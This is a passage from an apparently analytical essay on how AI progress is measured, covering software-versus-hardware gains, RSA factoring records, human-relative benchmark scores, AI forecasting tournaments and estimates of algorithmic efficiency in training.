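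The choice of problems probably inflates this figure. Bixby began with a library of 2,791 problems and removed many that were too easy, a few that were too hard, and some duplicates. Solution times tend to improve most on hard problems. Grace found that in SAT competitions between 2007 and 2011, times fell by 9% a year for problems that had taken less than a second and by 24% a year for those that had taken over 100 seconds. The test problems were also modern, and nobody designed a 1991 solver for them. A planner in 1991 would have posed smaller problems, which would have left later versions less room to improve.

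Progress was also uneven. For a class of linear programs, which have no whole-number requirement, Bixby reported that software had become 3,300 times faster and hardware 1,600 times faster by 2004. Between 2004 and 2011 the software hardly improved, so the average rate in either period would have been a poor forecast for the other.

Grace's own study covered satisfiability, game playing, factoring, physics simulations, operations research (which includes integer programming) and machine learning. She concluded that gains from software had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, or a third to a half of the total. Only some of her evidence came from replays. For chess and Go, she compared the overall rise in ratings with rough estimates of what faster hardware adds, and hardware accounted for about half the rise in both games. The physics figures came from a report in favor of more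 funding for simulations, and Grace warns that its authors probably chose examples with fast progress. Her machine learning records track accuracy without separating the effects of software and hardware, and they end just as neural networks were taking over the field.

Grace's range is still often cited, but it deserves less weight than that suggests. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) repeats it "with low confidence" and adds that the group had not recently examined the subject. Software's share was somewhat more than half in the chess and SAT replays, averaged over the order of events, and higher still in the integer-programming tests. Grace chose fields where progress was easy to measure, and the six she covered differ so much that their average is a poor guide to any other field.

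### What a factoring record measures

Grace could not separate the effects of better methods and better machines on progress in factoring. An RSA number is the product of two large primes, and RSA encryption is secure only while nobody can recover those primes from the product. In 1991 the company RSA Security published a list of such numbers as a challenge. Over the two decades before Grace's study, the largest number that anyone had factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year. The processor time used to set each record also grew about ten-thousand-fold, so the records reflect larger computing budgets as well as better methods and machines.

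Later records show the problem more clearly. In 2020 a team factored RSA-250, which has 250 decimal digits, or 829 bits. *RSA-250 Factored* (2020) reports that the work took about 2,700 core-years (years of computing on one processor core), spread over tens of thousands of machines. The record stood for more than six years, until Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number (Weis, 2026, *RSA-896*).

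The record therefore rose from 250 to 270 digits between April 2020 and September 2026, an average of about three digits a year, but the whole rise happened within 16 days. The ability to factor numbers did not change that abruptly. Emmanuel Thomé, a member of the team behind the 2020 record, said in Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* that RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much computing as RSA-250, and that factoring it was "certainly feasible". The cash prizes had ended long before, and nobody with enough machines had wanted to use that much computing on it.

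Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). GPUs are the chips that also run most AI models. An earlier step of similar size, up to 862 bits, tripled the work. If the step from 862 to 896 bits does the same, RSA-896 needs about nine times as much computing as RSA-250, or about 24,000 of the 2020 team's core-years. By that rough estimate, each GPU did the work of about 800 processor cores.

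That factor of 800 reflects changes in both hardware and software. A modern GPU does far more arithmetic than a processor core, but only for a program written to use it. The 2020 team had used CADO-NFS, an open-source program for processor cores, and Weis had Anthropic's model Claude adapt it to GPUs. AI agents also helped with RSA-260, as kjfriedo reports in *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*. The underlying method, the number field sieve, did not become significantly faster, according to *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of Weis's account. But the programming needed to move an existing method onto better hardware became easier.

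Spending changed too. Weis's job ran at low priority on up to 2,048 otherwise idle GPUs in a data centre. A record set on idle machines looks the same in the series as one set on rented machines, though very few people could have paid to rent that many.

In *cuda-mpqs*, Heinrichs and Januszewski describe a GPU version of the quadratic sieve, an older method than the number field sieve. They used it in July 2026 to factor RSA-155, a 512-bit number. Two months later, Weis used the number field sieve, also on GPUs, to factor an 896-bit number. The difference of 384 bits can't all be due to the method, because Weis had far more machines and the quadratic sieve program only accepts numbers of up to 512 bits. Grace would have preferred to track how many digits people can factor in a fixed amount of time. If the machine were also fixed, as in the SAT experiment, that series would measure progress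 in software alone.

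## Human performance as a fixed reference

Replays work only for programs that can attempt the same problem. A chess engine can't recognise speech or label photographs, but people can do all three. Researchers have therefore scored machines relative to people, so that speech, vision, games and language can share a chart. This avoids linking programs through long chains of shared opponents, but it assumes that "human level" means much the same on every test.

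### From a raw score to a position relative to people

The usual normalisation sets the first machine score on a test to −100 and the human score to 0:

position = 100 × (score − human score) / (human score − first score)

A score of −50 means machines have closed half of the original gap. In the image-recognition contest ImageNet, for example, a program sees a photograph, names five categories, and is marked correct if one of them is right. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), the best program in 2010 was wrong on 28.2% of pictures, and the better of two trained human annotators was wrong on 5.1%, so the original gap was 23.1 percentage points. In 2012 the best program was 10.2 percentage points behind the annotator, which puts it at −44. A 2015 program was 0.6 percentage points ahead, at +3.

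AI Impacts also tried the task on five untrained people, drawn from its own researchers and their friends. With no time limit, they got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. Using that median as the human score greatly changes the comparison with machines.

| Year | Machine error | Position, trained annotator as zero | Position, untrained median as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | −100 | −100 |
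| 2012 | 15.3% | −44 | +40 |
| 2015 | 4.49% | +3 | +158 |

The normalisation only shifts and stretches the raw scores, so it keeps the distortions of a percentage scale. Programs' error rate fell by 26% a year up to 2012 and by 34% a year afterwards, but with the trained annotator as zero, progress appears to slow from 28 points a year to 16. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) at first described progress in image recognition as slowing down, then withdrew the claim in a correction. On a logarithmic scale, the error rate fell roughly linearly from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sharper drop in 2012 when deep learning arrived.

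### How long machines took to pass people

AI Impacts used two human reference points per task and asked how many years machines took to get from one to the other. AI Impacts (2020) summarises several of the results.

| Task | Range crossed | Approximate years |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | 49 |
| English draughts | Beginner to superhuman | 38 (1956–1994) |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | Over 30 (before 1987 to 2017) |
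| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner to high professional | 20 |
| ImageNet | Untrained to trained person | 3 (2012–2015) |

Some of these dates are uncertain. The 49-year figure for chess comes from AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), but the group's separate history of chess programs dates superhuman play to Deep Blue's victory in 1997. AI Impacts gives 1951 as the date of the first published program that could play a full game. A crossing that ended with Deep Blue would therefore have taken at most 46 years, so the 49 years must end later than 1997. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* relies mainly on Wikipedia, whose accounts disagree in places.

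Early Go programs rarely entered human tournaments and so had no ratings. For the beginner date, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, relies on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a hobbyists' wiki. The end date is based on a three-game match in May 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. Three games can't establish who is stronger, so Grace also cites a version of AlphaGo announced that October, which won 89 of 100 games against the May version. If the May version could beat Ke Jie more than 11% of the time, the October version should beat him more than half the time. This assumes, as Elo ratings do, that results against one opponent carry over to another, but it leaves a wide margin for error.

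A short crossing can mean fast progress or a narrow human range. In chess the range is wide, from about 800 Elo points for a beginner to the record of 2882. Covering those 2,082 points in 49 years takes 42 points a year, close to the 37.6 that Thompson and colleagues measured for chess programs since 1957. On ImageNet, the untrained median of 81% corresponds to odds of 4.3 to 1 and the trained annotator's 94.9% to odds of 18.6 to 1. On the Elo curve that is a difference of only 256 points, or 85 a year over three years. Machines crossed the human range about sixteen times as quickly on ImageNet as in chess, but their rate of improvement was perhaps only twice as high. (The odds of beating a player and the odds of naming a picture are not really the same unit, so the factor of two is rough.)

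The beginner level on ImageNet also depends on those five volunteers. If AI Impacts had set it at the best volunteer's score, 89%, the 2012 program would not have reached beginner level, and the crossing would have taken less than three years.

Machines can also start near expert level. Diabetic retinopathy is an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, defines expert level as the average of 14 eye doctors, who detected 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy patients. The first algorithm, in 1996, detected more cases than the doctors (88.4%) but cleared fewer healthy patients (83.5%). In late 2016 a Google algorithm reached 97.5% and 93.4%, which Johnson counts as level with experts or slightly better. She says this took about ten years, although her dates are twenty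 years apart. On a normalised chart, the 1996 algorithm would sit at −100, alongside the first chess program, which could barely play.

### Why newer benchmarks reach human level sooner

*Dynabench* (Kiela et al., 2021) contains the best-known chart of this kind. It shows machines taking decades to reach human level on older benchmarks and only a few years on newer ones. Our World in Data's *Test scores of AI systems on various capabilities relative to human performance* uses a later version of the same dataset, with results from 1998 to 2023 on twelve benchmarks that range from handwritten digits to school mathematics and computer programming.

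Speech recognition has one line on that chart, from Switchboard, a collection of recorded telephone conversations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a longer record, which began in the late 1980s. It scored speech recognisers by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number in a reference transcript. As systems improved, the institute moved from read sentences to news broadcasts, telephone calls and meetings, so its record consists of several overlapping curves. Word error rate does not need a human score, so each curve can continue after machines pass people. But human transcribers' error rates depend on how carefully they work, so when machines passed them depends on which transcribers are used for comparison.

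Kiela and colleagues took the steepening lines as a sign of a problem with the benchmarks rather than of faster progress in AI. They argued that models with superhuman scores still failed on simple examples and in real use, so the benchmarks were not measuring what people hoped. They built a platform on which people write new test questions while trying to fool the current best model.

The chart's construction would also make recent lines steeper even if progress had not sped up. Data that end in 2023 can show a 1998 benchmark taking up to 25 years to reach human level, but can show a 2018 benchmark taking at most five. Suppose the time to reach human level is spread evenly from 1 to 20 years, whatever the starting date. Every benchmark from 1998 would have reached human level by 2023, after 10.5 years on average. Only the fastest quarter of those from 2018 would have done so, after an average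 of three years. Comparing only the benchmarks that had reached human level would wrongly suggest that progress had become more than three times as fast.

Benchmark makers add to the effect because they tend to pick problems that look solvable soon. A test of school mathematics word problems for language models would have been useless in 1998, because every system would have scored zero. By the time such a test appears, machines have often already made much of the slow early progress that an older series would have recorded. The choice of tests to chart also matters. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that performance on vision and language benchmarks sometimes improves steadily, sometimes stops improving for a long time, and sometimes stalls and then jumps. A chart of a dozen well-known tests may leave out most of the stalled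 ones.

The quick successes do show that machines were improving. SuperGLUE, for example, was deliberately made harder than GLUE, the language test it replaced, so reaching human level on both is a real improvement over reaching it on GLUE alone. But calculating the rate of improvement requires knowing how much harder SuperGLUE is, and the distance to human level does not measure that.

The human scores are uneven as well. The 5.1% error rate on ImageNet comes from one person who labelled 1,500 pictures, so sampling error alone gives it a 95% interval of about 4.0% to 6.2%. The 2015 program's 4.49% lies inside that interval, and its developers measured it on a different set of pictures. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* notes that for some tasks researchers have compared machines only with experts, so there is no way to tell when machines reached the beginner or average level. According to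 *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, people without special skills have mostly taken the tests that humans find easy.

The scale is nearly useless above zero. A program that labelled every ImageNet picture correctly would reach only +22, because the annotator was just 5.1 points short of a perfect score. In English draughts, programs achieved perfect play in 2007, thirteen years after they passed people, and can't improve further. Go programs still had plenty of room to improve after passing people. AlphaGo won 89 of 100 games against its own earlier version, a gain of about 360 Elo points in the months after it beat Ke Jie.

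### Forecasters and bots on fresh questions

Forecasting tournaments avoid several of these problems. The questions are new in each round and concern future events, so no model can have learned the answers in training. As Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out, forecasting has no absolute scale either, because even a perfect record means little if the questions were easy. People supply the reference point by answering the same questions.

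Since 2024, the forecasting website Metaculus has run six rounds comparing teams of AI bots with ten professional forecasters chosen for their past accuracy. For each question, it calculates 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probability each team gave to the outcome that occurred. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the true outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. If every event had a 50% chance, a bot that answered 30% or 70% at random would score about −9 against a perfect forecaster, who would always answer 50%.

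| Round | Bots' average score | 95% interval | Bots in the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 9 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 10 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 | 10 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 | 10 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 | About −7 to 6 | 10 |

The 2024 rounds are hard to compare with the later ones. In the first, Metaculus combined nine bots. In the second, it used a single bot, chosen by its selection rule, and deliberately gave the professionals questions that were more uncertain than the rest. Both rounds had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* covers the first round to include numerical and multiple-choice questions, which the bots handled badly.

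The bots were probably improving during this time. One of Metaculus's own bots, which used GPT-4o throughout, fell from 4th of 55 in the first round to 82nd of 96 in the fourth, presumably because its rivals got better. Metaculus warns that the bot's prompt changed slightly and that ranks depend on who enters.

The large gain between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026 is more trustworthy. The scoring formula was the same, and both times Metaculus chose the ten bots that did best on a separate set of questions, so lucky guesses on the compared questions could not get a bot into the team. Spring had fewer multiple-choice questions, the bots' weakest type, but this explains little of the gain, since the bots' 2025 score is still −18.7 when reweighted to the spring mix. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* reports that the professionals had three days per question in spring instead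 of two, which should have helped them. The gain is about four standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance.

Some of the improvement may come from a larger field. The ten best of 173 bots will tend to be stronger than the ten best of 96, even if the typical bot is no better. The field grew again in summer 2026, to 274. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals led the top ten bots by 0.26 points per question, while a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12. The p-value of the 0.26-point lead is 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way. So the summer result is a statistical tie and doesn't show further improvement since spring.

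The gap between the two sides also depends on the scoring rule. In spring the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 questions, which would happen only about once in a hundred tournaments if each side were equally likely to win each question. The average score was still nearly level because the bots often won by larger margins. When Metaculus ranked individual professionals and bots together, professionals took all top ten places in mid-2025, nine in spring 2026 and six in summer.

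The human reference isn't entirely fixed, either. The professionals have practised together over several rounds and have better AI tools for research, though those Metaculus asked thought learning to work as a team had helped them more. If people improve with AI's help, the gap between people and machines understates how much the machines have improved. The same is true in chess, where top players learn from engines.

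ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the superforecasters were still ahead in October 2025, with a Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) of 0.081 against 0.101 for GPT-4.5. By July 2026, the institute had concluded that the best systems were probably level with the superforecasters (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*).

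That agrees with the Metaculus result, but the benchmark's published scores make a poor capability series. *The Copier Line* points out that the superforecasters' underlying score had not changed since July 2024, yet their published index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the institute's rescaling method had shifted. It also finds that 442 of the 527 forecasters on the leaderboard did worse than the market prices they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat them. A system could therefore rank highly by copying the market. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer, makes a similar objection in *Not So Fast* and adds that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's own small sample of client work.

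## Estimates of training efficiency from published models

Researchers can also measure progress without comparing machines with people. They choose a level of performance, such as a certain accuracy at recognising photographs, and track how much training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) developers need to reach it. A fourfold reduction in arithmetic means the same thing in every field, so researchers can compare progress across fields even though accuracy, game ratings and translation scores have no common unit.

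### Savings in compute as a unit

The compute-equivalent gain of a better method is the factor by which it cuts the training compute needed for the same performance. If a laboratory needs 1,000 units of compute to reach 70% on some test, and a new method reaches it with 250, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 4. Effective compute is the actual compute multiplied by this gain. If the laboratory then uses the new method with 3,000 units, its effective compute is 12,000 units, the amount the old method would have needed to produce an equally good model. Nobody has trained that 12,000-unit model, so the figure depends on the assumption that the gain is also 4 with larger amounts of compute.

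Hernandez and Brown (2020) published the first well-known series of this kind in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They trained newer networks, mostly from existing open-source code, and counted the operations each one needed to match the ImageNet accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet took 90 passes through the training images, at 0.77 billion operations per image. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, took four passes at 0.39 billion. It needed 44 times fewer operations in total, because it made 22 times fewer passes and used half the operations per image. Over those seven years, efficiency doubled about every 16 months, or grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. Moore's law, the doubling of hardware efficiency every two years, would have given a factor of 11 over the same period.

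VGG-11, from 2014, reached a higher final accuracy than AlexNet but needed 38% more operations to match AlexNet's accuracy, so it isn't part of this frontier series.

The factor of 44 depends on some small choices. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 passes, and if its training had ended there, the factor would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that shrank the newer networks' adjustments during training. The smoothing often raised these networks' measured efficiency two- to fourfold but hardly changed their final accuracy.

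Other tasks gave faster rates. In translation from English to French, a 2017 network needed 61 times less compute than a 2014 one. In the video game Dota 2, OpenAI retrained its system to the same level two months later with a fifth of the compute, partly because the system no longer had to adapt to changes in the game. Hernandez and Brown chose tasks that had attracted heavy investment and that everyone agreed had seen large progress, so their rates are probably higher than the rate for AI as a whole.

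### Replacing one threshold with a regression

The estimated rate of progress can vary greatly with the accuracy threshold chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) calculated how quickly compute requirements fell for various levels of ImageNet accuracy. Accuracy here is the share of pictures a program labels correctly with one guess each, and AlexNet scores about 63%.

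| Accuracy to reach | Time for the required compute to halve |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months |
| 70% | 7.5 months |
| 80% | 6.7 months |
| 84% | 5.4 months |
| 88% | 0.7 months |

Old methods could reach the easy levels with a little more compute, so new methods save little compute at those levels. Reaching 88% with old methods might take an astronomical amount. The last row implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of nearly 250,000 a year, but that figure shouldn't be taken literally.

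To avoid depending on one level, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted one equation to many published models. It predicts accuracy from training compute, the number of training images and the date, which stands in for everything that compute and data do not explain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists estimate productivity, as the growth in output left over after counting labour and capital. On this estimate, better methods halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every nine months (95% interval 4 to 25 months), a reduction by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

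They also divided the improvement in accuracy between methods, compute and data. As with the logic solvers, the shares depend on the order in which the changes are counted, so they averaged over every order. Better methods accounted for between 25% and 71% of the improvement, depending on which two models they compared, and the share was larger in the early years. The equation assumes a constant rate of improvement, but the researchers warn that their data are too sparse to show whether the rate was constant.

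### The equation for language models

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, applied the same idea to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by loss on three standard collections of text. A model's loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the words that actually come next. Their starting point was a scaling law, an equation that predicts loss from the size of a model and the amount of text in its training. They added terms for the date:

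L = E + A / N_eff^α + B / D_eff^β

N_eff = N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)), D_eff = D × e^(h(Y − Y₀))

L is the loss, N the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), D the amount of training text, Y the publication date and Y₀ a reference date. A, B, α and β are constants.

| Part of the equation | What it represents | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| E | Loss that no amount of training can remove | The preferred version sets it to zero, because the data give a poor estimate of it |
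| A / N_eff^α | Loss because the model is too small | Every architecture benefits from size in the same way, at every date |
| B / D_eff^β | Loss because there is too little training text | Every architecture benefits from text in the same way, at every date |
| The two factors with e | Better methods, which act like a larger model or more text | Progress is steady, and all models of the same date use equally good methods |

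Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so effective compute grows at the rate g + h. If g were 0.30 a year and h were 0.69, effective compute would double in ln 2 / 0.99 = 0.70 years, or 8.4 months, which is the doubling time Ho and colleagues found (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3 months). The compute needed for a given loss therefore fell by a factor of 2.7 a year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3.

They tried about 90 versions of the equation. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median of 7.8 months, with a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. They also tested for a single change of pace by letting the rate differ before and after a chosen year. The rate was clearly faster after the start of 2017, but the difference was usually marginal for other cut-off years. The test could have missed a modest change.

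The estimate is less reliable over long periods. Extrapolation suggests that improvements in methods between 2014 and 2023 had the same effect as using 22,000 times more compute, but no pair of models in the data shows a gain of even half that factor. The total is also sensitive to the rate, since a doubling time of 8.4 months gives a factor of only about 7,400 over nine years.

The same equation can estimate the effect of a single invention. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That gain equals about two years of progress at the average pace. Tests on longer passages of text might have shown a larger gain.

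### When some laboratories have better methods

The assumption that all models of the same date use equally good methods is false. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed for a given capability differed between developers by a factor of up to 61. If these differences were unrelated to how much compute each developer used, they would add noise to the estimates rather than bias. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that the two are probably related, because laboratories choose the size of a training run after seeing how well their methods work.

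The bias arises because researchers can't observe h, the growth rate of effective data, directly. They estimate how fast loss falls with time and how fast it falls with more data, then divide the first by the second. If the laboratories with the best methods also use the most data, the regression attributes some of the effect of their methods to the data, so it overestimates the effect of data and underestimates progress in methods. If laboratories with better methods use less data because they need less, it overestimates progress.

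Whitfill simulated both cases using the dates and dataset sizes from the language-model study, with a true growth rate of 45% a year. The regression gave 16.5% when the correlation between the quality of methods and the amount of data was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The sizes of these errors depend on how much laboratories are assumed to differ.

Some evidence suggests that the published rate is too high. The exponent β was about 0.37 in experiments that held methods fixed, but only about 0.04 in the regression on published models. Because the growth rate is calculated by dividing by β, a value nine times too small would make the exponential growth rate (not the yearly multiple) nine times too high. With the larger β, the doubling time would be more than six years instead of 8.4 months, and training efficiency would grow by about 12% a year instead of multiplying by 2.7.

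Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the correction is probably too large. Part of the gap between the exponents may come from setting E, the loss that cannot be removed, to zero. This part of the loss makes total loss fall more slowly in percentage terms, both with more data and with time. Leaving out E therefore lowers the estimates of both exponents but changes their ratio, which gives the rate of progress, very little. Consistent with this, Ho and colleagues report that including E hardly affects the doubling time. However, the selection problem remains, and it applies to nearly every estimate based on published models.

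### Catching up and advancing the frontier

Estimates for recent models are much higher. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, again uses fixed thresholds. Scher took a dozen levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks and tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach each level so far. From 2023 to 2025, the compute needed for the median level fell by a factor of 16 each year. An average weighted toward the better-documented levels gave a factor of 57, which Scher rounds to 60.

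The rates for single levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000 times a year. A critic argued that the result was largely due to two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Any later model that matched them would therefore look remarkably efficient. Scher repeated the analysis without the two models, and the average fell from 57 to 44 while the median stayed at 16. The critic withdrew the claim but still considered the method unreliable. For the following year, the critic expected about a 13-fold improvement and Scher expected about 20-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

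The mechanism the critic described is real even if it doesn't explain Scher's result. GPT-5 performed about as well as Grok 4, which had come out a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training compute. Anson Ho points out in a 2026 review for Epoch AI that a fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. The gap came from the two companies having different methods, not from OpenAI inventing a fivefold improvement in that month.

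Scher measured catch-up, which is how quickly the compute needed to reach a capability falls after somebody first reaches it. Later developers know that the level is attainable, and they can train a small model on the output of a larger one (distillation). Progress at the frontier is the extent to which better methods raise the best performance achievable with a given amount of compute. It is harder to measure because it requires knowing how older methods would have performed with amounts of compute that nobody tried.

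In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues tried to measure progress closer to the frontier. They took capability scores estimated from many linked benchmarks and assumed that a model's score C depends on its training compute F:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k measures the benefit of more compute, and b measures the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Llama models. Models within a family share the same methods and differ mainly in compute, so comparing them avoids much of the selection problem. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The analysis excludes models believed to be distilled.

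The weak point is k, which comes from only twelve models. The Llama 2 family implies that the compute needed falls by a factor of 4 each year, and the Llama 3.1 family implies a factor of 20. Across all the families, the factor ranges from 1 to 50. The method also assumes that improvements reduce compute by the same proportion at every scale.

Catch-up is usually faster than progress at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* finds that the compute needed for modest levels of capability fell by a factor of up to 8,000 over its sample period, while improvements shared by the whole industry raised efficiency by a factor of only 7.5. Advances at the frontier came mainly from larger training runs. The older language-model study's estimate of 2.7 times a year and Scher's estimate of 16 or more measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that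 progress sped up.

For policy on who can build a dangerous model, the relevant rate is catch-up, or how quickly the computation needed to match an existing capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates that it falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Two years after a developer first reaches a capability with 10²⁶ operations, others could match it with about 10²⁵ at the slow rate and 3 × 10²² at the fast one.

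### How far apart the estimates are

Anson Ho, who led both studies by Ho and colleagues, found that published estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including their error margins. Ho's own best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

| Source | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | AlexNet-level image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times | None given |
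| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition from 2012 | 2.5 times | 1.4 to 8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Linked benchmarks, most capable models | 6 times | 1 to 50 |
| Scher, for MIRI | Catch-up on ten benchmarks, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 (overall guess) |
| Anson Ho, for Epoch AI | All training, including post-training | 10 times (best guess) | 2 to 50 |

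The range is wide partly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they used, and models with known compute have often not been run on the same tests. Estimates also vary with the method. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives a main estimate of 6 times a year, but its two alternative calculations give 10 and 20. When Ho and colleagues updated the data for the 2024 study, the central estimate stayed near 3 but the upper end of the interval rose to 64.

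Anson Ho accepts that Whitfill's objection may be devastating for the 2024 estimate, but still thinks a fall of several times a year is likely because quite different methods give similar results. A direct comparison supports this. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a saving of 2 to 5 times a year. Because many of the studies rely on the same rough compute estimates, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but it still makes a rate as low as 12% a year hard to believe. Ho's central figure of 10 times a year is much less secure, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a more cautious 2 to 6, based on one 2024 study.

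### What "algorithmic" includes

Researchers usually call these savings algorithmic progress, but much of them may come from better training data. A regression on size, compute and date can't separate the effect of better learning methods from that of cleaner text. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* counts better algorithms, data and training techniques together.

The distinction matters because it is hard to find enough new algorithms to explain the higher rates. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are fairly similar. Part of the explanation may be that a few inventions save more compute in larger training runs. Another part is better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered and artificially generated text, and they spend billions of dollars on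 data.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a critique revised in February 2026, estimates what produced one such saving. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, the researcher Andrej Karpathy could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests with nanochat, a small model that cost $73 to train. The critique attributes this 600-fold saving to cheaper hardware (a factor of 6), better learning methods (5), more efficient use of the chips (2.5) and better data (8). These factors are guesses by a writer who disclaims expertise. If they are about right, everything except hardware together improved by a factor of 1.9 a year, and learning methods alone by a factor of 1.26.

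Distillation also complicates estimates of training efficiency. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the performance of the larger model BERT and took about 3% as much compute to train. Counting only DistilBERT's training would show a more than 30-fold reduction in compute, although DistilBERT could not have existed without BERT. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability but doesn't by itself produce a new one, so it should be included in estimates of catch-up but not of frontier progress, where it would be misleading.

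Post-training further trains a text-predicting model to follow instructions or reason through problems. The 2024 language-model study excludes it. Newer studies use scores from finished models, so they capture some of its benefits, but they usually leave out the compute it requires because companies publish little about it. Early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had a gain of roughly 10 times on some science and mathematics tests. Part of that gain comes from shifting compute from training to use, since these models do far more calculation for each answer, but a series based on training compute counts all of it as an improvement in training efficiency.

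The falling price of running models is a partial check on the training estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that, after allowing for cheaper hardware, the price of a given score on a hard science test fell by a factor of 3.2 a year for models that anyone can download, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 6.8. That is close to the factor of 2.7 for training, and the paper takes this as a sign that the two methods agree. The February critique attributes most of the fall in running costs to distillation. If that is right, the two rates have different causes and their similarity may be a coincidence.

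### From cheaper training to greater capability

An efficiency series records the compute needed to reach a level of performance that somebody has already reached, so it misses the gains from the inventions that made that level possible. Hernandez and Brown suggest that scaling up an earlier game-playing program to the strength of AlphaGo could have taken 1,000 times as much compute or more. No series includes that gain, because nobody trained the earlier program at that scale. They think such gains may be 100-fold or more, so their factor of 44 could greatly understate progress in image recognition.

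Converting a saving in training compute into a gain in capability requires an estimate of how much extra compute improves performance (k). A tenfold saving does not mean that models become ten times as capable. On the scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, better methods would raise scores by about 0.3 units a year if training compute were held constant. At that rate, closing the gap of about 1.05 units between GPT-4 and GPT-5 would take three and a half years. The uncertainty about k gives a range of 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, so closing the gap could take from two to ten years.

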